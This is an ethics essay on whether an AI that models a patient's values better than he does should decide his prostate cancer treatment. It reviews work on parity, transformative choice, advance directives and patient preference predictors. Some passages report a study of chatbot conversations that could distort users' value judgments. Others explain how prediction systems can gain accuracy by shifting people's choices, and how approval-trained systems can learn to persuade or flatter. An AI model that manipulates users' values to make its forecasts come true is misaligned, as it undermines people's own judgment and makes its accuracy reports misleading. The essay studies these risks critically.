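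Moran's point covers any choice the man can settle by thinking, even what to have for lunch. It doesn't cover his moods or how he will feel about pads in three years, because he can't settle those by thinking. It also applies only to his own view of himself. The surgeon has to rely on evidence about his values, including what he tells her, and a reliable forecast of his choice is good evidence. So Moran's point gives the man a reason not to let the AI deliberate for him, but it gives the surgeon no reason to wait until he has finished deliberating.

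### When reasons do not rank the options

In some choices there may be no best option to find. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) considers choices where each option is better in some ways and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Someone might taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and find neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, then adding enough whipped cream to definitely improve the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still find neither tastier, in which case the desserts were not equal to begin with. Chang describes such options as *on a par*. They differ greatly in kind but are close in overall value.

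A model that gives each option a single number can't represent this. If A is the pie, A⁺ the pie with cream and B the sorbet, then

V(A) = V(B) and V(A⁺) > V(A) together imply V(A⁺) > V(B)

The model always produces a winner or an exact tie, even if the person has no such preference. The formula for inferring a patient's weights from his choices does the same.

Suppose our man's life so far shows that he thinks the spread of his cancer at least twice as bad as needing pads, and at most four times as bad, but nothing about him picks out a number in between. Surgery that left 14 more men in 100 in pads was better for him only if the number was above 2.8, so neither treatment wins. If a new technique cut the 14 to 13, the threshold would fall to 2.6, and there would still be no winner. (This is a rough picture, since Chang does not think that parity is just vagueness about the right number.)

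Chang thinks that people in this position can create a reason by committing themselves. Someone torn between philosophy and law can put her will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may make it true that she has most reason to be a philosopher. Unlike a promise, her commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can undo it later. If she never commits herself, she drifts into one career or the other. The man with cancer might resolve to be someone who has it removed and puts up with the consequences, or someone who lives with it and carries on singing. Until he does, neither description is truer of him than the other. An ethics article from the University of Oxford applies Chang's idea to medical treatment, and concludes that it makes sense to deliberate hard and choose actively even when all the other reasons fail to settle the choice.

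Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, grants that a power to create reasons by willing can "seem mysterious". A more practical doubt is whether the man's difficulty comes from how the treatments compare or only from how little he knows. If he only lacks information, a better-informed AI could tell him the answer. The test with the cream can't decide this by itself. Someone who can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins still can't tell after a coin is added to one of them, even though one jar does hold more. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons, such as which dessert tastes better to them now, or whether a week of severe pain would hurt more than a year of moderate headaches. But someone comparing desserts has tasted both, whereas the man has never worn pads, and the dialysis study suggests that he may misjudge them. Better information would surely remove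 some of his difficulty. The treatments are on a par for him only if he would still find neither better once he had that information.

If the two treatments are on a par, there is no better one for the AI to identify more accurately than the patient, so premise 5 doesn't entitle it to decide. The patient would also have less to complain about if the hospital chose for him, since neither treatment is worse. He would lose only the chance to commit himself to one of them.

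### Choices that change the chooser

Bloom and Paul, in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, tell a joke about a behavioral economist who is agonizing over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she teaches people how to decide, and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up. She yells at him that this is serious. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks the joke works because numbers leave out something that matters in such choices. She calls some experiences, such as becoming a parent, emigrating or going to war, *transformative*, because people can't properly imagine them in advance and come out of them caring about different things.

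Bloom and Paul describe someone who could become either a dentist or a pianist. The future dentist would rate her happiness at +4 and be glad she hadn't become a pianist. The future pianist would report only +2 but insist a life devoted to music was far more satisfying. The ratings come from two people with different values, and neither is the person who has to choose. She is troubled by whose values should count, and an AI that picked dentistry for its higher score would have assumed an answer to that question.

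The man could face a small version of this. Suppose that after surgery he would get used to pads and come to think the cancer spreading was five times as bad as needing them, while after years of monitoring he would worry less about the cancer and think its spread only twice as bad. Since the threshold for choosing surgery is 2.8, he would approve of whichever option he had chosen. Even if the AI predicted both figures perfectly, the predictions would not settle which one to use.

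But prostate surgery probably isn't transformative in Paul's full sense. It may change the patient's sex life and confidence, but he will most likely still love the same people and want to sing in the same choir. Her argument applies much better to having a child than to most medical treatment.

### What choosing is worth

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), distinguishes three reasons people have for wanting a choice. The first is *instrumental*. A diner who orders for herself, for example, is more likely to get a meal she enjoys. Choice also has *representative* value when the result is supposed to express the person. A husband may want to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even if a shop assistant has better taste. Choice has *symbolic* value when adults normally make a decision for themselves, because taking it away from one of them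 marks him as incompetent or inferior.

An accurate AI affects these values differently. The instrumental value of the man's choice shrinks as the model improves, and may become negative. The symbolic value depends on custom. He would be humiliated if he were the only patient on the ward whose treatment a machine selected, but much less so if machines selected everyone's. The representative value is more durable, because a present chosen by correctly guessing what the husband would have bought is still not one he picked. Medical decisions differ in how much representative value they have. Many people would want the choice between removing a cancer and living with it to reflect who they are, but few would care whether the choice of stitches did.

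Experiments that Bloom and Paul describe fit this pattern. People are uncomfortable tossing a coin to decide whose life to save, but happy to toss one to decide between the opera and the theater. Bloom and Paul also admit that insisting on choosing for oneself can be perverse. If a reader knows that a website reliably picks books he enjoys more and learns more from, he gives up some enjoyment and learning by choosing his own.

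### Owning a choice made with an algorithm

The man could get advice from the AI and still make the decision himself. Bloom and Paul agree that the final choice should stay in the person's hands, but they disagree about whether that is enough. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable if an AI worked out the relevant figures, as long as they then made the choice. Paul thinks that for a life-changing decision they must also imagine the lives on offer, and that someone who only reads off the scores hasn't chosen authentically. (This is a narrower sense of authenticity than fitting one's values.)

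A choice can also feel like a person's own and yet go against their values. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, gives the example of Hallie, a manager who is committed to hiring fairly. She uses an algorithm to cut more than 250 applications to 15, interviews six people, and hires one who does the job well. Nobody coerced her, and she is satisfied. But filters of this kind may well reproduce or worsen human bias, so she has probably broken her own commitment without noticing. Karlan points out that we can weigh an author's reasons for ourselves when we read an argument in a book, but a deep neural network often gives us no reasons to weigh.

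The man would be in Hallie's position if he agreed to surgery on the advice of a system that gave no weight to his caring for his wife. He would sign the form willingly and feel that the decision was his, but that feeling is weak evidence that the decision fits his values.

### Being wrong about one's own good

Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, argues that autonomous people can be mistaken about their own good, even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He rejects what he calls the *agent-constitution of the good*, a kind of view one might reach by reasoning that if choosing forms values, whatever a person chooses is good for them. On this view, if an autonomous woman with diabetes decides not to take insulin, taking it isn't in her interest. Kious accepts that interfering with such decisions is typically wrong. He suggests we miss that people can be mistaken about their own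 good because, in private decisions, we usually fail to notice the limits on what can be good for someone.

Moran, Chang and Scanlon can all accept that a person can choose badly. Deliberating about what is worth wanting would be pointless if one couldn't get it wrong. For Chang, a commitment can create reasons only when a person's other reasons leave the options on a par, and going without insulin is clearly not on a par with taking it. For Scanlon, a choice can be worth having even if the person uses it badly. None of these views supports telling the man that choosing surgery makes it best for him.

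He also held most of his values long before his diagnosis. He has spent decades singing, working and looking after people, and an AI with access to his messages would find plenty of evidence of what he cares about. Even if people construct some preferences on the spot, the breast cancer surveys suggested that patients' goals are fairly stable.

But a man can have settled values without a settled rate of exchange between them. In the example, his history fixed the ratio only to between 2 and 4. An operation that spares 5 men in 100 from spread would clearly suit him if it left fewer than 10 more men in pads, and clearly not suit him if it left more than 20. In those cases the AI can work out what suits him without a decision from him. Between 10 and 20, his settled values don't give an answer, and the 13 to 15 in the ProtecT figures fall inside that range. Chang's argument therefore still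 holds for close decisions, which are the ones patients find hardest. Moran's applies more widely, because a man can reconsider a value he has held for forty years. Scanlon's still holds mainly for the representative value of large decisions, since that doesn't depend on the man's values being unsettled.

### Predictions that people act on

So far the AI has only described the man. If he learns what it predicts, or even that it has made a prediction, he may choose differently.

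*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about prediction. Box A contained a dollar. Box B contained three dollars if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B.

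In the larger of the two experiments played this way for money, 42 to 45% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box. Across the two experiments, mentioning an AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. Predictions by human experts had this effect too. In invented scenarios about job interviews, phone plans and freelance work, people gave up the sure benefit in 27% of choices when an AI had made a prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

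Naito and Shirado don't call this irrational, since a person may treat her own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. That reasoning favors taking only Box B if she thinks the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. But participants in the larger experiment put its accuracy at about 62 or 63% on average. They rarely said they preferred one option to the other, so the experiment is evidence that predictions change behavior, but it provides little evidence about whether they change values.

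In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, it always predicted that they would take both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because more people in the second group began taking both boxes. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A more ordinary explanation is that those people learned that Box B was always empty. Either way, the AI appeared to get better at predicting people without learning anything about them. A hospital could produce the same effect by offering early surgical appointments only to the men it expected to want surgery.

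None of the AI systems in these experiments actually predicted anything. A system with a real record of success might influence people more.

### Asking a chatbot what matters

People also ask AI systems directly what they should value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They had a language model rate each conversation for several risks, including the potential for distorted value judgments, by which they mean that a user leaves moral judgments, or the understanding of their own values, to the AI. A user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a question of values might be a mild case, and one who says she trusts only its ethical guidance might be a severe case.

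Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that about 1 conversation in 2,100 has severe potential to distort the user's value judgments, and about 1 in 70 has mild potential. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential. The risks were greater on personal subjects. About 5% of conversations about health and 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

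Users mostly asked for this. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they seldom disputed the verdict. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval was below average when conversations showed signs that a user had actually made a value judgment or taken an action at odds with their own values.

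These figures measure risk, and Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where Claude had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgments. They did find about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached, often to a partner or relative. Many of these people regretted it, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred. But the method could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person whose values had really shifted probably wouldn't complain.

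The word "distorted" also implies that the person already had a value for the AI to distort. If the man has no settled view about pads and asks a chatbot how much they should matter to him, its answer may give him one. It would be hard to show that this value was wrong, but fair to say that he hadn't worked it out for himself.

### Accuracy gained by influence

A system can close the gap between its prediction and a person's choice by correcting the prediction or by changing the choice, and an accuracy score doesn't show which it did. Suppose that 60% of men like ours would choose monitoring if nobody told them what to expect. A system that predicts monitoring for all of them is right 60% of the time. Now suppose that it tells them its prediction, and that a quarter of the men who would have chosen surgery go along with it. If *p* is the share who would have chosen monitoring anyway and *q*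 the share of the others who switch, its accuracy becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)*q* = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7

The system has gained ten percentage points without any more information about anybody. It would gain most from men whose options were on a par, since they have the least reason to resist, yet for these men there was no right answer to predict.

A system can do this without being designed to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on video and shopping sites. These systems can gain an incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. If a company trains an AI adviser to have its recommendations accepted, the training rewards persuading a hesitant patient as much as understanding him. Training on user approval is also risky, because people gave high ratings to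 the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. A system trained to please the patient could learn to tell him confidently what he values when he doesn't yet have an answer himself.

A friend or a deliberative doctor can acceptably change what a person cares about by arguing with them, because the person can answer the arguments. A system that only tells the person what they will choose gives them no argument to answer. If they then choose it, their choice counts as a correct prediction, even if the prediction influenced it.

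Researchers could measure the effect by showing the prediction to a random half of a group of patients and hiding it from the rest. In the example, the system would be right about 70% of the patients who saw its prediction and 60% of those who didn't, and only the 60% would measure how well it predicted choices it hadn't influenced. This method works for a single prediction, but less well for someone who has used the same assistant for years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that personalized systems can anchor people to values they held in the past. If an assistant has drafted a man's emails and chosen his reading for a decade, part of what it learns about his values comes from its own suggestions, and hiding one prediction about his prostate would not remove that influence.

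## What an accurate model of someone's values may be used for

If an AI system models the man's values better than he does, the hospital has options besides obeying it or switching it off. These range from having the system remind him of something he said last month to using its estimate of his values to deny him a treatment he has chosen. The reasons for deferring to him rule out some of the uses in between but not others.

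Four of those reasons matter here: he may get better results by deciding for himself, the model may contain errors that nobody has found, he may have a right to decide even if he doesn't know best, and he may form some of his values by choosing. The table applies each reason to six uses of the model, ordered by how much of the decision they take from him.

| Use of the model | Results, if the model is better than he is | Undetected errors | His right to decide | Forming values by choosing |
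|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out a conflict with his stated priorities | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if he gets reasons as well as a forecast |
| Drafting an advance directive for him to approve | Allowed | Allowed, if he checks it | Allowed | Allowed, if the draft leaves open what he hasn't settled |
| Setting a default | Allowed | Allowed for reversible steps | Allowed, if he knows and can easily refuse | Allowed for minor choices |
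| Acting for him until he withdraws permission | Allowed | Allowed for reversible steps | Allowed | Allowed for minor choices |
| Speaking for him once he lacks capacity | Allowed, if it beats the alternatives | Allowed, with human review | Allowed, unless he left other instructions | No objection, since he can't choose |
| Overriding him while he has capacity | Required | Doubtful, but less so as testing improves | Forbidden, except perhaps to prevent very grave harm | Forbidden where his values leave the choice open |

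### Pointing out a conflict

If the man has often said that staying dry matters more to him than almost anything, and then asks for surgery, a system with a record of those remarks could point out the conflict. NUS Medicine describes the predictor under development in Singapore as a "patient co-pilot", meant for people who know what matters to them but struggle to combine it with complicated medical information. It is supposed to lay out the trade-offs, show which values led to each suggestion, and point out inconsistencies.

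None of the four reasons counts against this. The man can check the claim, because he knows what he said and whether he meant it. He can also think about two things he cares about that conflict, rather than only a forecast.

The co-pilot also suggests treatments, which is riskier because a patient who sees the suggestion first may adjust his account of his priorities to fit it. Asking about his priorities first would be safer. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* allows AI to identify possible priorities and prompt questions, but not to replace the patient's current account while he can take part. It also cites a 2025 review which found that preference prediction often served clinicians or the running of the service, and that few studies helped patients understand their own preferences. A hospital could buy a co-pilot to help its patients but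 use it mainly to shorten appointments.

### Drafting instructions for him to approve

An *advance directive* is a document in which a person with capacity states how doctors should treat him if he loses it. The man in our example might want one before an operation, in case a stroke leaves him unable to decide. Most people never write one. Two of the ethicists who responded to Earp and colleagues suggested that a P4 could fill one in for the person to correct and approve, and *Beyond presumed autonomy* proposes a similar personalized living will, prepared with the help of AI.

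His approval does more than confirm that the draft is accurate. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) quotes Buchanan and Brock's remark that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A will works the same way. A father who signs one leaves his house to his daughter, whereas a hundred affectionate letters only show that he would probably have wanted her to have it. A P4's predictions, like the letters, are only evidence of what someone would want, however accurate they are.

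Funer and Hempeler therefore want developers to put as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting what they would have written. Earp and colleagues answer a similar objection by noting that health services have promoted directives for decades with little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to get care that fits their goals. A model that drafts directives could satisfy both sides if people read the drafts. A tired man may sign a fluent five-page draft without thinking about it. The hospital could ask him a few of the questions before he sees the draft, and the draft could mark the questions that his record doesn't settle.

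### Defaults and delegation

A default is what happens if the man does nothing. If the model predicts that he will choose monitoring, the hospital might book his first blood test and tell him how to cancel it. The hospital can't make surgery the default in the same way, because a surgeon needs his actual agreement and can't infer it from silence.

Defaults also differ in how hard they are to change. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions*, considered three roles for a predictor when a patient lacks capacity. It could serve as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that stands unless there are compelling reasons to think the prediction conflicts with the patient's values. If these defaults were applied to a patient with capacity, a weak one would leave him in charge,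 because he could simply say no. A strong one would override his decision unless he could prove the prediction wrong.

A patient can choose to delegate some decisions to a system that models his values. He might let it schedule his tests, choose his incontinence products and turn down appointments he would find pointless. Someone who believes in the patient's right to decide has no reason to object, since the patient is using that right. But he must be able to withdraw his permission without showing that the system made a mistake. Delegation suits frequent decisions that are easy to reverse.

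He could also tell the surgeon to do whatever the model recommends for his prostate, much as patients ask their doctor to choose for them. She would still have to describe the recommended operation and get his consent. If he consents because he trusts the model, he has made the decision, though he may not understand why that treatment suits him.

### When the patient cannot decide

All these uses depend on the person being able to say no. Funer and Hempeler report that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when someone has to make a key decision about their treatment.

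While the man has capacity, his refusal is structurally decisive in Groll's sense, and works like an order. Once he is unconscious, he can't give an order or form new values by choosing. Unless he left an order in a directive, his doctors and family have only evidence of what he would have wanted, and better evidence should then carry more weight. Premise 5, which gives the decision to whoever can best combine the facts with his values, is much more plausible when he can't decide for himself.

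The best predictor of a patient's choice isn't automatically the one who should make it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on that decision. A predictor can help only with the first. Relatives may also have a claim to be involved that doesn't depend on how well they predict the patient's choice.

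Some people who can't decide alone can decide with help. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses Groll's distinction to separate two arrangements. In *supported decision-making*, others explain the options, help the person reach and express a decision, and then treat it as an order. In *surrogate decision-making*, someone else decides, even if the surrogate asks what the person wants and does it. A law in the Australian state of Victoria tells surrogates to follow the person's wishes unless that would cause serious harm. Barclay still counts this as surrogate decision-making because the surrogate makes the final decision.

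A system that predicts what a person would choose could be used to help her decide or to decide for her. Suppose a woman with mild dementia has to decide whether to go into hospital. If the system reminds her in simple words that she has always hated hospitals, and she then says what she wants, it has helped her decide. If she hesitates and the staff act on the system's prediction of what she would choose, they have decided for her.

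Many disability advocates want support to replace surrogates almost entirely, but Barclay argues that for people with lifelong severe or profound cognitive disabilities, having a surrogate decide often expresses more respect. Using a predictor adds a practical reason for caution, because people would be tempted to call its output the woman's own decision. Calling it a surrogate's decision at least makes clear that someone else is responsible for it.

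### The dispute over preference predictors

The idea of predicting the wishes of patients without capacity is older than the AI systems that now make it look feasible. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a very simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On a set of fairly easy hypothetical cases, the rule predicted patients' wishes as accurately as relatives did (78.5% against 78.4%). They suggested that a refined version could supplement or replace surrogates, or that people could choose between the two in their advance directives. They also asked whether it matters more which decisions are made for people or who makes them.

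Rid and Wendler turned this into a detailed proposal in 2014. A companion paper, *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), outlines a survey of 110 to 130 questions about people's circumstances, attitudes and treatment preferences. Doctors and families would consult the predictor only if they knew neither what the patient wanted nor which treatment was medically best.

Critics objected that such a system would treat the patient as a member of a demographic group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed the P4 partly in response, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A system based on surveys might predict that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding,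 while a P4 trained on her own writing might predict that she would accept it.

The personalized patient preference predictor (P4) drew more than fifteen published responses. One objection is that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a person's preferences. Earp and colleagues replied in 2024 that nobody demands this of relatives. If a father recently told his daughter that he would refuse a ventilator, she can report his wish without understanding his reasons. In 2026 they added that a P4 could cite evidence for the family to assess, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. That would be useful, but the family should check that the email exists, and even a real email may not have influenced the prediction.

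*It is not about autonomy* (Annoni, 2024) argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires letting him choose, not just giving him the right treatment. If matching a patient's presumed wishes were enough, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a patient with capacity because she reasonably assumed he would prefer it. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) replies that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. The current choice of a patient with capacity has clear priority, and deceiving him undermines that choice. When a patient can no longer choose, following his values respects his autonomy more than relying on someone else's view of his interests does.

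The two sides are partly talking about different things. Annoni is right that no prediction can restore an unconscious man's sovereignty, but his treatment can still be authentic, as Earp and colleagues argue. Annoni still thinks predictors could be justified as a way of honoring the patient's identity or easing the burden on his family.

Some patients may care how others work out their wishes, and might hate having a machine read their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would ask people in advance and make the system voluntary. For people who weren't asked, they list several options in their 2024 paper, from getting a relative's permission to not using the system, without endorsing any of them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9%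 would want a predictor to help if a car accident left them without capacity. This is a good reason to offer predictors widely, but it doesn't justify using them for the 15.2% who were opposed or for people who were never asked.

Families may find it hard to go against a prediction. The Bioethics Today commentary *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates and doctors might become morally or even legally obliged to follow a P4 that worked well. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 German doctors for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, and 55 raised overreliance as a risk unprompted. Experienced surrogates were more welcoming. Of the 26 interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, but a major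 theme was that surrogates should control how decisions are made.

Earp and colleagues would let families ignore the P4 unless the patient had asked for it, and would keep people responsible for the decision. They also see a benefit in disagreement, because a son who has to explain why he rejects the prediction may realize he is thinking of his own needs. An anonymous reviewer of their 2026 paper objected that even an optional system could make families feel obliged to use it. The researchers accepted the risk and proposed small trials to measure that pressure.

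Earp and colleagues agree with a critic named Schwan that a P4 should predict the treatment that fits the patient's values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. If a morbid fear of needles would have stopped a man from agreeing to a drip, they don't think doctors should withhold the drip once he is unconscious.

This answer is a problem for the usual test, which Earp and colleagues also propose to use. A P4 that correctly discounted the man's fear of needles would be marked wrong, because its prediction would not match what he said he would choose. Only a test that compared predictions with considered choices would avoid this.

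### A search engine instead of a predictor

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's records contain evidence of what he wanted, the family could read it directly, and if they don't, the P4 will produce a plausible guess based on what people in general write.

Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain damaged after a car crash, and would be paralyzed if she survived. If Alice messaged a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than paralysis, her family needs that message, with its date and context, more than a P4's paraphrase. If she never discussed anything relevant, the P4 may still predict that she wants life support. The evidence could also conflict, for example if Alice spent years defending her church's opposition to withdrawing life support but recently confided her doubts to a friend. A model trained on all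 her messages would tend to reproduce the view she expressed most often.

Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which searches the patient's records and shows relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and against treatment. She admits that this would expose more private information about the patient and the people the patient wrote to.

The proposal works well for statements like Alice's, but the dilemma leaves out the possibility that evidence is spread over many choices, none of which settles the matter alone. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a small neural network used 20 of a person's answers to predict how they would decide new cases. A relative who read the same 20 answers would probably struggle to work out how much weight the person gave each factor. This defense works better for a P4 built on structured choices than for one trained on old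 emails, where Marchegiani's doubts are strong.

A retriever also involves interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, it lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, but many donors would want doctors to do everything possible to save them. A family could spot that mistake, which is an advantage over a P4, but they might not notice a message the search missed.

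Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, avoid the objection to impersonal data in a different way. When nobody knows what a patient would have wanted, surrogates decide by his best interests, which Funer and Hempeler describe as what would benefit him most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer. General information about what people want is relevant to that judgement. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictors could make such decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, and that intensive care units make many of them.

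They call this use relatively uncontroversial and suggest that developers start with it. It avoids the dispute over autonomy, but a prediction's accuracy is even harder to check without an answer from the patient to compare it with. Some of these patients also have no relatives to notice a mistake, so a hospital would need someone else to question the prediction on their behalf.

### From unconscious patients to capable ones

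In the commentary *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows*, Segers (2023) warned that the case for using algorithms to predict patients' preferences reopens the question of whether to overrule considered preferences, possibly even those of competent patients. Segers didn't recommend overruling them. But if relatives should defer to a predictor because their judgment is biased and often wrong, it is fair to ask why patients shouldn't do the same, since their judgment can also be biased and wrong.

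Earp and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the P4 should not override people who can still decide for themselves. The case of the man who fears needles shows that an argument about accuracy is not enough to support their position. While he has capacity, his doctor must accept his refusal of the drip. If he faints an hour later and never gave instructions for that situation, Earp and colleagues would let her insert it. She knows as much about his values as she did before, but he can no longer refuse. That difference matters only if his refusal counted for more than evidence of what he values.

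The example is less straightforward if he refused in advance. Suppose he told the doctor, while he had capacity, not to put in a drip even if he passed out. Dworkin's reasoning about the Jehovah's Witness suggests that this instruction should stand. A predictor that treated it as a symptom of his fear would still be overriding a decision he made with capacity, even though it did so later.

One of the German doctors in the survey by Benzinger and colleagues wrote that "irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate" and complained that the predictor didn't allow for them. A better predictor could anticipate such decisions, but they are legitimate only if the hospital accepts that the patient may choose something that doesn't fit his values.

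### The man wants surgery and the model favors monitoring

Suppose that a month after his diagnosis, the man is calm, has seen the ProtecT figures, and chooses surgery. The hospital has a model that did well in trials on men with the same disease. It estimates that he would find the spread of his cancer 2.4 times as bad as needing pads. Surgery leaves 14 more men in 100 needing pads than monitoring does, and is the better choice only if he would find spread more than 2.8 times as bad. The model's estimate therefore supports monitoring.

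Before mentioning the model, the surgeon should ask the patient why he wants the operation, so that the model's estimate can't influence his answer. If his reason rests on a factual mistake, she can correct it, and the disagreement may disappear. But suppose he says that he can't stand the thought of leaving a cancer inside him and waiting for the next blood test.

She should then tell him that the model only narrowly favors monitoring. She should explain what information it used, how often it was wrong in trials, and who paid for it. It would help to show him some of the evidence, such as a message in which he told a friend that he would hate wearing pads. He might reply that he was joking, or that he no longer feels that way. She shouldn't tell him that he "really" wants monitoring, because that treats the estimate as settled and his answer as a mistake.

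Next she should ask whether the model has left anything out, starting with the dread he has just described. Count the badness of needing pads as 1. For every 100 men like him, surgery prevents 5 cases of spread, worth 5 × 2.4 = 12, and puts 14 more men in pads, at a cost of 14. Monitoring is ahead by 2. Now let *a* be how much worse it would be for him to live with an untreated cancer than to live without his prostate, apart from the outcomes already counted. Only some men suffer spread or need pads, but every man on monitoring would have to live with the cancer, so surgery is better if

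12 + 100*a* > 14

or *a* > 0.02. If living with the cancer would be even a fiftieth as bad for him as needing pads, surgery fits his values better. (The sum assumes that he would stay on monitoring, which many men don't.) A model could do well in trials and still be wrong about him because it left out something this small.

The model may have included his dread. It may have learned from his messages that doctors once watched a shadow on his lung for two years, and that he stopped mentioning it after a few weeks. The surgeon should tell him this too, because it suggests he may adapt better than he expects. But he might still want the cancer removed, even if he would soon stop thinking about it.

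She can offer him another week or two to think, and a conversation with someone who hasn't seen the model's estimate. But she shouldn't keep offering more time until he gives the answer she expects, because he has already had a month and at some point further delay amounts to refusing him.

If the patient still wants surgery, a surgeon who cares only about results should treat his insistence as evidence and update the model. If monitoring still comes out ahead, the surgeon would in principle refuse to operate. But a margin of 2 per 100 men is so small that the patient's distress at being refused, or the trouble of finding another hospital, would probably outweigh it. Judged by results alone, overruling him would make sense only if the model showed a large difference and already accounted for his reasons.

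Surgery is permanent, so someone worried about undetected errors, his or the model's, would lean toward starting with monitoring and perhaps getting a second opinion. The case for waiting weakens once he has understood the figures, responded to the model's evidence and kept to his choice, because more delay is less likely to uncover a mistake.

If he has a right to decide, the surgeon shouldn't turn him away solely because the model predicts that monitoring would be better for him. If she has other reasons to decline, she should refer him to a colleague. His right would be stronger if he were refusing an operation that the model predicted would be better for him.

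The view that people form values by choosing also favors operating if his history fixed the ratio only to somewhere between 2 and 4. The model's figure of 2.4 is then more precise than his values are. By choosing surgery after thinking it through, he may have settled a question that his past left open, and the hospital should update its model of him instead of recording an error. If his history did point to 2.4, his choice might still show that he has reconsidered, or it might be a mistake that he is entitled to make.

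The surgeon should therefore operate if the patient still wants her to. The hospital could ask him a year later whether he would make the same choice again, and ask the same of men who followed the model's advice, though men may get used to whichever treatment they had.
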